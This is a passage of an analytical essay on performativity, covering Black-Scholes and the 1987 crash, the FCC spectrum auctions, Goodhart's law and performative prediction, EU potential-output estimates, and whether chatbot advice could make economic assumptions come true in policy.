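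Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, goes further than the other sceptics and denies that Black-Scholes was ever self-fulfilling, even between 1973 and 1987. The theory behind the formula describes how share prices move, and Brisset takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted it. On this argument, option prices could match the formula without the theory being true of the market. A dealer who sold options at the formula's price and hedged exactly as the theory prescribes could still be ruined by a sudden fall that the theory treats as nearly impossible.

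Brisset is right about the theory, but MacKenzie's strongest claim is about option prices, and those did move. People can make a prediction come true even when the theory behind it is false, and this can happen outside finance too. If employers cut jobs because they have read that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the forecast has come true. But that doesn't show that they had been paying workers roughly what their output was worth, which is the assumption behind the forecast.

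MacKenzie's case still holds in a modest form. For some years before 1987, traders with the formula probably reduced the differences in implied volatility between options on the same share. Mixon's evidence on the general level of prices does not contradict this, and it is hard to see how traders could have spotted such differences without this formula or a very similar one. But they needed the exchange in order to trade on those differences, and the exchange and later institutions probably explain more of the change in the market as a whole.

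### The spectrum auctions

People also often cite the sale of radio frequencies in the United States as a case of economic theory shaping a real market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, began to auction licences in 1994 with advice from game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. The committee that awarded Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson the 2020 Nobel prize in economics featured these auctions as a practical application of their work.

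The auction was hard to design mainly because licences for neighbouring areas can be worth more together than apart. A telephone company bidding for one area wants to know whether it will also win the one next to it. In a combinatorial auction, it can offer a single sum for the pair. The FCC chose a format in which companies bid on each licence separately. Bidding on all the licences stays open over many rounds, so a company that is losing one area can still change its bids on the others.

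Nik-Khah's doctoral thesis, *Designs on the Mechanism* (2005), found insufficient evidence for the usual story that game theory was applied successfully. *What the FCC auctions can tell us about the performativity thesis* (Nik-Khah, 2006) then argued that game theory had not dictated the auctions' format, so they could not show economists making their theories true. Nik-Khah and the historian of economics Philip Mirowski give much of the credit for the format to telecommunications companies, which hired game theorists to argue for rules that would suit them. An essay in New Statesman (2020) argues that market designers in general served their main clients, who wanted to privatise public assets, and not the public.

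The philosopher Francesco Guala defended the theorists in *Getting the FCC auctions straight* (2006). He replied that theory and laboratory experiments did play a role in the judgement that the chosen format was better than the combinatorial one, and that Nik-Khah's account therefore doesn't undermine the case for performativity. Guala also granted that the two accounts were largely complementary, which seems the best reading. A company's interests explain why it paid for an argument, but not why the FCC found one company's argument more convincing than another's. But if able theorists could recommend different formats, theory alone cannot have settled the matter. The auctions also failed to spread the licences among many companies, as the government had wanted them to.

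A similar quarrel broke out over a later auction, completed in 2017, which moved some television frequencies to mobile broadband. ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020) reports criticism by the economist Glen Weyl, who pointed to academic and business ties between economists who helped design the auction and economists who helped private equity firms profit from it. Milgrom answered in Digitopoly's *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (2020) that the FCC had asked him and his company for a design because it had no easy answers to the problems caused by interference between stations. The two accounts are compatible. Theory affected each auction because someone with money or authority had asked for it. An official who consults a chatbot has usually been given a job to do as well, and if the minister has already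 decided to halve the rise in the minimum wage, the official may only want an argument for doing so.

### Chatbots that repeat the textbook

The sceptics' position applies easily to language models, because the economists in a labour ministry have read much of the same material that the models were trained on. If a chatbot warns that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment, the ministry may have been saying so for decades. In that case the chatbot saves someone a little work but doesn't change policy. MacKenzie and colleagues advise that when an appeal to economics seems to succeed, one should always ask whether something else produced the outcome. When the appeal comes from a chatbot, one has to ask this about both the economics and the chatbot.

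Still, the history of options suggests that an old idea can have new effects when more people can use it. Dealers had been hedging for generations before 1973, and the exchange let many more people do it. Chatbots could similarly spread the economics already dominant in ministries to town councils, small charities and local newspapers that have never employed an economist. They could also keep an assumption in use after economists have begun to drop it, because the older texts remain in the training data. Both effects would entrench the assumption but would not be enough to make it true.

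To tell whether a chatbot influences a ministry or only repeats what its economists already assume, a researcher needs cases in which the two disagree. Suppose the ministry's economists have always assumed that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces low-paid employment by 0.5%, while the chatbot gives a figure of 2%. If briefings start to use 2% after officials get access to the chatbot, it probably influenced them. If both had used 2% from the start, the briefings would look the same whether or not the chatbot influenced them.

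An experiment could go further by randomly assigning officials to draft a briefing with or without the chatbot. Those without it would need their normal sources, meaning colleagues, textbooks and a search engine. Otherwise, the chatbot's measured effect would include anything they could have learned from a textbook.

Outside the laboratory, a researcher could compare ministries that adopt chatbots at different dates, but would face the same problem Mixon found with the spring of 1973, because a ministry might introduce a chatbot in the same month as it loses half its economists or gets a new minister. A change in the model would make a better test. Suppose an update moved the chatbot's usual answer from 2% to 0.5%, while the published research and the ministry's staff stayed the same. If briefings adopted the new figure within weeks, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was doing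 more than repeating what officials already believed. The researcher could check whether the figure was moving anyway by looking at ministries that used a different model, whose answer had not changed.

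## The case that wide use can undermine a model

The Black-Scholes formula is also the usual example of counterperformativity, in which using a theory makes the world less like it. In the 1980s large investors used the formula to protect themselves against falling share prices, and their selling probably deepened the crash of October 1987.

### A home-made put

An investor with shares trading at $35 can buy a put that gives the right to sell them at $30. The investor can lose at most $5 a share plus the cost of the put, however far the price falls. But puts are expensive, and buying them year after year uses up a good part of the return on the shares. In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, thought of a cheaper way, as MacKenzie and Bamford describe in *Counterperformativity*. A dealer who has sold a put can hedge it with trades that make money when the put pays out. An investor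 who makes the same trades without selling a put has in effect created one. Leland later founded a firm with John O'Brien and Mark Rubinstein to sell the service as portfolio insurance.

Suppose a pension fund wants to protect 100 shares, now at $100 each, against falling below $90 in the coming year. If interest rates are zero and volatility is 20%, the formula tells the fund how many shares to hold at each price, with the rest of its money in cash:

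| Share price | Shares to hold |
|---|---|
| $110 | 87 |
| $100 | 73 |
| $90 | 54 |
| $80 | 31 |

If the price soon drops from $100 to $90, the fund sells 19 shares. If the price then drops to $80, it sells another 23, and by then it holds so few shares that further falls do it little harm. When the price recovers, the fund buys the shares back for more than it sold them for. If it sells 19 shares at $90 and buys them back at $100, it loses $190. According to *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a stories.finance recollection by a member of the official inquiry's staff, these losses were supposed to total less than the price of a put.

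Most insurers traded futures on the S&P 500 index instead of the shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to sell. Selling futures while keeping its shares gives a fund much the same protection as selling the shares.

This works well for one fund, whose 19 shares are too few to affect the price. But the formula takes the share price as given. If hundreds of large funds sell a fifth of their shares on the same afternoon, their selling lowers the price, and at the lower price the formula requires each fund to sell more.

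Sanford Grossman, an economist at Princeton, warned about this two months before the crash. In *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (1987), he pointed out that a real put has a price everyone can see. If most investors wanted to get out of shares before they fell by 25%, puts that paid out at that level would become very expensive. The high price would deter some investors and lead others to keep cash ready to buy shares cheaply after a fall. A home-made put has no such price, so nobody knows how many others plan to sell.

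Grossman turned this into a model with three dates. At the first, an unknown fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance, while other investors decide how much money to set aside for buying shares that become temporarily cheap. At the second, news arrives and the insured investors trade. At the third, prices return to what the news justifies. Because the investors setting money aside must guess how many others are insured, they set aside enough for an average case. If the true number is much higher, there is too little money to absorb the selling, and the price at the second date falls further than the news justifies. Grossman thought the effect was tiny in 1987 compared with what would happen if half of all pension fund managers took out insurance. Some brokers were already trying a remedy called sunshine trading, announcing large orders in advance to give buyers time to gather.

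### 19 October 1987

The banker Nicholas Brady chaired the official inquiry into the crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had risen from 777 in August 1982 to 2,722 in August 1987. The task force thought portfolio insurance had contributed to the last stage of this rise, because pension managers who felt protected had put more of their money into shares.

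The fall began on Wednesday 14 October with two pieces of news unrelated to option theory. The American trade deficit for August was $15.7 billion, about $1.5 billion more than the markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely takeover targets fell sharply.

Investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance. As prices fell, insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market had dropped by about 10%, and the typical formula required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a drop of that size. On $60 billion, that came to at least $12 billion, but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly, and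 over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out what was coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday the Dow fell by 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929. The S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and futures on it by 29%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of that market's volume excluding market makers' own trades. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. The task force noted that these sales were only a small fraction of what the formulas required. A futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that if he tried to make all the necessary sales, the price would "go to zero". MacKenzie and Bamford cite an estimate by Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein that, on the assumptions behind Black-Scholes, a 29% fall had a probability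 of 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

It is still unclear how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Insurers sold about $6 billion of shares and futures on a day when the two markets together traded almost $41 billion, and standard models could not explain how so little selling could cause so large a fall. Leland, who had invented portfolio insurance, offered an explanation with Gennotte in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990). In their model, investors look for news in prices. When the price drops, they suspect that the sellers know something bad, so they hold back from buying, and a crash can occur even with relatively little hedging. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an investment manager's article, reports their finding that if insured shares make up 5% of the market and nobody else knows of the insurers' plans, the insurers' sales can set off a fall of 30%.

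That result shows only that insurers could have caused the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) came closer to testing whether they did. They applied a general theory of how far a sale of a given size should move a price, and found that the 1987 fall was about as large as the theory predicted. Kyle had worked on the task force's staff, so the study is not entirely independent.

Some evidence points the other way. Grossman (1988), in *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, found in ten months of daily data that share prices were no more volatile on days with more computer-directed trading in New York. But insurers sold mostly futures, in Chicago, and an average over ten months is a poor guide to a day when they all had to sell at once. Share prices in London had also dropped 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which could suggest a cause that had little to do with American insurers.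 But a hurricane had closed the London market on Friday, so it was partly catching up with New York's losses, and American mutual funds were selling there too.

Most likely, ordinary bad news started the fall and portfolio insurance made it considerably worse. The former staff member writing for stories.finance blames Leland's firm and its imitators for having "sold the idea to too many investors", which is what Grossman had feared.

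### The skew that followed

Before the crash, the prices of index options fitted the formula closely. Afterwards, puts that pay out only after a large fall became much more expensive relative to other options, and this skew has persisted.

An invented example illustrates the size of the skew. Suppose an index stands at 100, interest rates are zero, and two puts expire in three months, with exercise prices of 100 and 90. The 100 put implies a volatility of 20%. At that volatility, the 90 put would cost $0.71. With a skew, it might imply 28% and cost $1.73, so protection against a severe fall would cost more than twice what the formula gives at 20%.

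In 1980, spreading would soon have narrowed such a gap. Since the 1987 crash, traders have known that selling such a put can ruin them in a day, which probably helps to explain why spreading no longer flattens the skew.

The same formula therefore seems to have had opposite effects. Traders who used it to compare options brought option prices closer to it, while funds that used it to insure their shares made share prices fit its assumptions less well. It makes little sense to ask whether a theory is performative without specifying which of its assumptions is meant and how people are using the theory.

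### Traps, games and precautions

MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish three mechanisms of counterperformativity and call portfolio insurance an example of one of them, the gamma trap. Gamma is the rate at which an option's delta changes as the share price moves, so it determines how much a hedger has to trade when the price changes. In the pension fund's table, the fund has to sell about two shares for each dollar the price drops from $100. A gamma trap occurs when hedgers must sell into a falling market, or buy into a rising one, in amounts large enough to push the price further in the same direction. This can happen with many kinds of derivative, and MacKenzie and Bamford suspect that small gamma traps are common.

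People who game a model, by contrast, undermine it knowingly. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks packaged thousands of mortgages into securities, and credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade them. The agencies let the banks download these models, so a bank could test different packages until it found the one with the highest interest payments that would still get a good rating. Since risky borrowers pay more interest, this was close to searching for the riskiest loans that could still get that rating. The ratings stayed much the same while the loans behind them got worse, and demand for such securities encouraged more reckless lending.

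Securities backed by subprime mortgages defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford consider the assumptions defensible given past experience and argue that gaming of the model made them so wrong. Gaming is probably only part of the explanation, since a fall in house prices would have caused heavy losses on honestly chosen loans too. But the past experience came from loans that nobody had selected to beat the model.

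In the remaining mechanism, people deliberately use a model to make the market behave less as the model assumes. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and it requires deposits to cover possible losses. A risk model that uses the bell curve treats large price movements as nearly impossible, so when one happens, the model's estimate of risk jumps and traders suddenly have to deposit much more. They may have to sell assets to raise the money, which makes prices still more volatile. Hoping for a calmer market, the corporation switched to a family of distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had championed in the 1960s, in which extreme movements are fairly common. A large movement hardly changes such a model's estimates, so the required deposits do not jump.

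Warnings about policy are often meant to prevent what they predict. A health ministry that forecasts 10,000 deaths from a heatwave and opens cooling centres in response hopes that its forecast will be wrong.

### Policies that change the rules they rely on

Economists knew versions of this problem before sociologists named it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the statistical relationships in economic models partly reflect how people expect the government to behave. When the government changes its policy, people change their expectations, and the relationship that justified the new policy may disappear. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

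The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is normally 6%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because employers hire more when prices rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay. For years people expect 2% inflation, and in the occasional year when it reaches 4%, unemployment drops to 5%. A government looking at this record may conclude that it can have 5% unemployment permanently by accepting 4% inflation. This works for a year or two. Then workers and employers begin to expect 4% and write it into their wage agreements, unemployment goes back to 6%, and the country is left with higher inflation.

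Lucas belonged to a school of economists who assumed that people understand the economy as well as the economist does. If so, MacKenzie writes, "much government intervention will be undercut by actors anticipating its likely effects". Real people often pay less attention. An employer who never reads the central bank's announcements may go on behaving as before, so an old economic relationship can survive a new policy for years. The critique gives reason to expect such relationships to break down when a policy is large, lasting and widely known. A chatbot whose training texts discuss mostly small rises in the minimum wage could give bad advice about a very large rise, even if its advice about small ones is good.

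Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975 while writing about control of the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities use it for control. In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Credit ratings before 2007 fit this description well.

Suppose a chatbot advises the labour ministry to judge the minimum wage by the number of low-paid people in work, because that number has always risen and fallen with the amount of work available. The ministry then offers grants to employers who do not reduce their staff. Some employers keep everyone on but cut their hours, so the amount of work falls while the number of people in work stays the same. The two used to move together, as the chatbot said, but they stopped doing so because the ministry relied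 on its advice.

### When a forecast confirms itself

A simple equation shows when a forecast will draw the world towards it and when it will push the world away:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Suppose the outcome is the percentage of low-paid jobs lost after a rise in the minimum wage. Then *a* is the loss if everybody expects none, and *b* is the change in the loss for each percentage point in the forecast. *b* is positive if employers respond to gloomy forecasts by buying more self-service tills, and negative if the government responds by subsidising jobs.

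Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. A forecast of 4% then leads to a loss of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3%. The forecast was too high, but it still caused some people to lose their jobs. If the forecaster uses each outcome as the next forecast, the following outcomes are 2.5%, 2.25% and so on, approaching 2%. A forecast of 2% produces an outcome of 2%, so 2% is a fixed point. In general, the fixed point is a/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b.

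| a | b | Outcome of a forecast of 4 | After repeated re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Settles at 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | Swings back and forth, then settles at 0.67 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −5 | Swings ever more widely |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | Stays at 4, or at any other starting forecast |

A negative outcome means that jobs increase. With b = −1.5, a forecast that 4% of low-paid jobs will be lost leads the government to subsidise them so generously that they grow by 5%. If the forecaster then predicts 5% growth, the government does the opposite and 8.5% of the jobs disappear. A fixed point exists here too, at a loss of 0.4%, but re-estimation never reaches it unless it starts there. With a = 0 and b = 1, any forecast comes true. Merton's bank run is close to this case, at least in principle, since the bank survives if depositors expect it to and fails if they don't.

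An accurate forecast at a fixed point may not have caused the outcome it predicted. Imagine three countries in which a chatbot forecasts a loss of 2% of low-paid jobs and 2% disappear. In the first, a = 2 and b = 0, so the forecast had no effect. In the second, a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the forecast caused half of the loss. In the third, a = 4 and b = −1, so the forecast prevented a loss of 4% and was accurate only because the government's response happened to halve it. The chatbot is equally accurate in all three, so someone would have to change the forecast to tell them apart. A forecast of 3% would be followed by losses of 2% in the first country, 2.5% in the second and 1% in the third.

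The sign of *b* has a lot to do with whether people who act on a forecast are trying to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of machine-learning research on predictions that affect outcomes, compares two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after going home. Staff give those patients extra care to keep them from returning, so fewer do, which makes the prediction less accurate. The other predicts which patients are likely to die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor forecast, who then dies as predicted.

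Whether wide use supports or undermines a model also depends on whether each person who follows the advice makes it better or worse for the next. If a chatbot tells a few hundred school-leavers that electricians are scarce and well paid, those who train as electricians will probably do well, but if it tells a million, many of them will find too many electricians when they qualify. Black's subscribers did not have this problem with spreading, because they hoped to profit from a gap closing and other people's trades closed it. Portfolio insurers, however, needed somebody to buy what they were selling, and each new insurer made buyers harder to find.

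Several forecasters together can also cause instability that none of them would cause alone. Suppose two chatbots advise the same government, and each lowers the outcome by 0.6 points for every point it forecasts. With only one chatbot, the forecasts would swing back and forth but settle down. If both re-estimate from the same outcomes and make the same forecast, together they lower the outcome by 1.2 points for every point forecast, and the swings grow. A developer who tested only one chatbot would not have found this problem.

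### Correct forecasts in public

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when people's reactions to it change the outcome, which social scientists had worried was impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered forecasts such as the future price of a crop, which farmers may read before deciding how much to plant. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters to the leader or, out of sympathy, to the underdog.

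Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when a poll makes them feel sure of victory, so that the candidate's share of the vote is 81% minus half the share the poll predicts. If the poll predicts 60%, the candidate will get 51%. A prediction of 54% will be exactly right, because 81 − 27 = 54.

Simon's general argument uses a graph with the published forecast of a vote share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. A diagonal line marks where the forecast equals the result. Because a vote share cannot be below 0 or above 100 percent, the curve of actual results starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani reached their result with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem,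 a more general version of the same idea.

If either condition fails, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the candidate gets 55% when the polls predict 50% or less, and 40% when they predict more. The curve then jumps across the diagonal, and no published forecast can be right. The same can happen when the outcome has no bounds. With a = 1 and b = 1 in the equation for jobs, the outcome is one point above the forecast, however high the forecast is.

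The theorems prove that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it, either by knowing how people will react or by trying different forecasts and watching what happens. The example with b = −1.5 shows that using the latest outcome as the next forecast can fail. There may also be several correct forecasts, as in the bank run, and an economist who can make either prediction come true is influencing the outcome as well as predicting it.

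### Models that learn from their own effects

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought these questions into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Developers usually assume that a model will be used on data from the same distribution as its training data. That assumption fails when people act on the predictions. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the extra cost may cause the default the model predicted.

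The theory describes a model by its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and writes them as θ. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a piece of data z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

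The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the world it predicts. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model only has to fit the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model would fit those same data, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues asked when a developer who repeatedly retrains on the latest data will arrive at a stable model. Their answer involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the parameters change. The curvature γ is how steeply the error must rise around its lowest point. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

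ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The equation for jobs is a special case. If the forecaster uses squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of *b*. The condition is then that *b* lies between −1 and 1, as it does in the rows of the table that settle to a single value.

A stable model can still be much worse than the optimum. Suppose the average job loss is again 1 + 0.5 × forecast, but the forecast alarms employers in some districts more than in others. In half the districts, the loss is above the average by the amount of the forecast, and in the other half it is below the average by the same amount. A forecast of 2% then leads to losses of 4% in half the districts and 0% in the rest. The average is 2%, so retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. But the forecast is wrong by two percentage points in every district, so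 its average squared error is 4.

With a forecast of 0.4%, the districts would lose 1.6% and 0.8%. This forecast is too low in every district, but its average squared error is only 0.8, and the districts would lose fewer jobs than with the forecast of 2%. A developer who compared the two forecasts on existing data would still choose the worse one, 2%, because that forecast influenced the data. Everyone in the country has heard it, so the losses are 4% and 0%. On those data, the average squared error is 4 for the 2% forecast and 6.56 for the 0.4% forecast.

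The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that helps a hospital prevent readmissions may look inaccurate because the patients it marked as likely to return stayed at home. In 2021, John Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic therefore moved from searching for stable models to minimising performative risk directly. That fixes the test, but performative risk counts only errors, so a forecaster could lower it by making people more predictable without making them better off.

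Later work examines more closely who or what a prediction changes. Fybish and Susnjak describe work by Michael Kim and Perdomo on outcome performativity, in which a decision about one person affects that person's result, as with the patients. Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish two ways in which data can shift. A hospital's triage system might change which patients turn up without changing how their symptoms relate to their illnesses. Successful aftercare changes the relationship, since patients with the same symptoms become less likely to return. A chatbot's assumption about wages can come true only through a change of the second kind, because it concerns how employers respond rather than which employers there are.

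De Unánue and Sobrino object to searching for a resting point at all. They argue that the best model in government at one moment may soon be a poor one, because the system keeps changing along with the model. They cite a Mexican programme for targeting social services, whose interventions change the household profiles later fed into its model. They propose comparing a model with the agency's existing practice and continuing to revise the model. This is sensible advice for an agency that can observe its results within months, but a labour ministry that sets a minimum wage usually cannot do so that quickly.

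Language models differ from all these systems in how they learn about the results of their advice. A bank retrains its model on records of who repaid, while a language model learns from text that includes forecasts as well as findings. Suppose a chatbot forecasts a 2% loss of jobs, fifty briefings and newspaper columns repeat the figure, and a single study later finds a loss of 0.5%. The next version of the chatbot may still answer 2%, because most of the text gives that figure. Its forecast would then be stable, as at a fixed point, but the actual job losses would have done almost nothing to keep it stable.

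## Whether policies have made their own economic assumptions come true

Governments used economic models long before chatbots existed, so we can look for past policies that made their own assumptions come true. An assumption first has to get into a policy, and in 2014 the sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman described three ways this happens. Economists have professional authority, so a minister may accept a claim because an economist makes it. Economists also hold positions in finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Finally, they supply concepts and tools that officials use to think about policy, such as cost-benefit analysis or gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

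In their OUPblog summary, *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy*, Hirschman and Berman point out that policymakers often ignore economists' advice but still think with economists' tools. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right?*, Berman describes an "economic style of reasoning" that is closer to a first-year economics course than to research and focuses broadly on choice and incentives. She argues that it narrowed the options that American policymakers, especially Democrats, considered.

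A chatbot cannot hold a government post, although a ministry could give it some of the work. Its authority depends on how much officials trust it. It is best suited to supplying concepts and tools. To answer a question about the minimum wage, it has to choose which costs and benefits to list. An official may reject its recommendation but still use the list. If the list covers jobs and prices but leaves out how often workers quit, the minister may never hear that higher pay can save employers the cost of replacing staff.

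### How an estimate became a budget rule

The best-documented case in which a policy may have confirmed its own assumption involves estimates of potential output, the amount an economy can produce without inflation rising. Nobody can observe potential output, but finance ministries need an estimate of it to interpret a deficit. In a slump, tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises. If the slump is temporary, much of the deficit will disappear by itself. If the economy has become permanently smaller, the government has to raise taxes or cut spending.

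The European Union wrote this distinction into its budget rules. Heimberger and Kapeller (2016), in *The performativity of potential output*, explain how it worked in the years they studied, 1999 to 2014. The European Commission calculated each country's structural balance, which is the budget balance without the effects of the business cycle:

structural balance = budget balance − ε × output gap − one-off items

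The output gap is the percentage by which actual output is above or below potential output, and ε is the change in the budget balance for each point of the gap, about half a point in Spain. From 2005 the structural balance was the main indicator in the EU's fiscal rules. A government that missed its target had to improve its structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year, and a 2012 treaty required its signatories to keep structural deficits below 0.5% of GDP.

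The Commission estimated potential output by combining figures for capital, productivity and labour. The labour figure depended on the NAIRU, the unemployment rate at which wage inflation stays steady. The Commission estimated the NAIRU with a statistical filter that separates the trend in unemployment from temporary movements. The filter gives a lot of weight to the latest observations, so after a few bad years it treats much of the new unemployment as permanent.

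Spain shows how much this mattered. In autumn 2007, the Commission forecast a Spanish NAIRU of 8.2% for 2009. Then Spain's housing boom collapsed, and by autumn 2011 the Commission's estimate for that same year was 14.2%. Heimberger and Kapeller repeated the 2011 calculation with the older NAIRU:

| Spain in 2009 | With a NAIRU of 14.2% | With a NAIRU of 8.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Potential output | €998.0 billion | €1,043.5 billion |
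| Output gap | −4.7% | −8.9% |
| Budget balance adjusted for the cycle | −8.9% | −6.9% |

Spain's output and its actual deficit, about 11% of GDP, are the same in both columns. But the higher NAIRU adds two percentage points to the part of the deficit that the government was supposed to remove, which means four more years of cuts or tax rises at half a point a year.

Before the crash, the same method had erred in the other direction. Between 2005 and 2007, as builders hired more people, the Commission lowered its estimate of Spain's NAIRU for 2006 from 9.6% to 8.6%. This revision made the economy appear to have room to grow instead of running slightly above its potential, and it raised the adjusted surplus from 1.8% to 2.1%. Although the NAIRU is meant to exclude the effects of booms and slumps, Heimberger and Kapeller found that a measure of construction's share of employment accounts for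 about 96% of the variation in Spain's estimated NAIRU from 1999 to 2014.

They give good evidence of how the estimates tightened or loosened the rules, but they do not measure how much governments cut because of the estimates. One of their comparisons is also hard to believe. They calculate that Spain would have had an adjusted surplus of 7.7% in 2014, instead of a deficit of 2.2%, if its potential output had kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. That rate came from the years of the housing boom, when by their own account the estimates were too optimistic.

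### Cuts that made the estimate true

A low estimate of what the economy can produce comes true only if the cuts it leads to reduce that capacity. Fatás (2018) argues in *Fiscal Policy, Potential Output and the Shifting Goalposts* that this happened in Europe between 2008 and 2014. Economists call lasting damage from a temporary slump hysteresis. For example, firms that cancel investment or research during a slump may never make up for the lost years.

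An example using Fatás's figures shows the size of the effect. Suppose an economy can produce €1,000 billion a year, and a recession temporarily reduces output by €50 billion. The finance ministry wrongly assumes the whole loss is permanent. Taxes are 40% of output, so the ministry expects to permanently lose €20 billion of revenue a year and cuts spending by that amount. Each euro of cuts reduces output by €1.80, and 50% to 70% of that reduction is permanent.

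The ministry's economists then see output fall further than expected and lower their estimate of potential output again. For the cuts of 2010 and 2011, Fatás found that estimates fell by about 73 cents for each euro of output lost. If the ministry responds to the new estimate as it did to the old one, the results in billions of euros are:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in estimated potential output | 50 | 26 |
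| Spending cut | 20 | 10.5 |
| Output lost through the cut | 36 | 19 |
| Permanent part of that loss | 18–25 | 9–13 |

At the start, the economy had lost no potential output. After one round of cuts, between a third and a half of the imagined loss has become real, which matches Fatás's estimate. After two rounds, the permanent loss is €27 billion to €38 billion. In the earlier forecast equation, *b* is about 0.36 to 0.5, so the ministry's estimate partly confirms itself. The ministry will probably take this as proof that its pessimism was right.

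Fatás looked for each step in forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). When GDP in a euro country was 1% lower than forecast, the IMF reduced its estimate of the country's potential output by about 0.7% within a year. In 2010 and 2011, GDP fell further below forecast in countries that had planned larger spending cuts and tax rises, which implies that each euro of cuts and tax rises reduced output by about €1.50. Governments whose economies had done worse than expected then planned further cuts for 2012 and 2013. The lost output did not come back, and for every 1% by which a country's GDP had fallen short of forecast by 2011, the estimate of its potential output for 2015 ended up 1.6% to 1.8% below the forecast made in 2010.

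The link from bad surprises to further cuts is less certain than the other steps. Across 23 European countries, the surprises explain only 6% of the differences in how governments changed their plans. They explain about two thirds of the differences in the spending measures that 17 countries actually took, although governments had planned some of those measures earlier. *Days of future past?*, which covers 26 EU countries from 1995 to 2023, finds that governments tended to tighten budgets in bad times. It also isolates the part of this tendency that arises because estimates of potential output follow the business cycle.

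The rival explanation is that potential output had really fallen, so the pessimists were right from the start. This is plausible for Spain, where many people had trained for building work that was not coming back. Fatás replies that the 2010 forecasts already included this pessimism. If the pessimism had been correct, later results should have matched those forecasts, but they were worse, especially where governments had planned the largest cuts.

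That is a good answer, but the countries with the largest planned cuts in 2011 included Greece, Portugal and Spain, which were also in the deepest financial trouble. Forecasters may have underestimated that trouble as well as the effect of the cuts, and the two are hard to separate in a comparison of 15 or 23 countries. Some governments would also have had to cut whatever the estimates were, because investors had stopped lending to them. Fatás accepts that such cuts can start the loop without any initial mistake about potential output. Part of the loss was probably real from the beginning, and budget policy then made it larger.

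The same thing could happen through interest rates. After 2008, economists kept lowering their estimates of potential output in the United States, until the economy no longer seemed to have any slack. This apparent lack of slack was a primary reason for the Federal Reserve to keep raising interest rates, according to Coibion et al. (2018). Higher rates discourage investment, which may lower what the economy can later produce.

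Optimistic estimates seem less likely than pessimistic ones to make themselves come true. In *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?*, Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues (2019) warn that too much optimism about long-term growth can lead governments to run excessive deficits and build up debt. Fatás suggests that budget policy affects output more in recessions than in booms, so mistaken cuts may reduce output more than overly generous budgets raise it. He offers no new evidence for this, but Spain fits the pattern. Its high estimates of 2006 seemed accurate until the housing market collapsed.

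This is the closest thing in economic policy to Barnesian performativity, though it did not involve arbitrage. A legal rule set how governments had to respond to the Commission's estimates, and their response pushed the economy towards those estimates. But the Commission's method assumes that short-term slumps have no effect on long-term output. If Fatás is right, the estimates came true only because slumps do have such an effect.

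### Teaching people to be selfish

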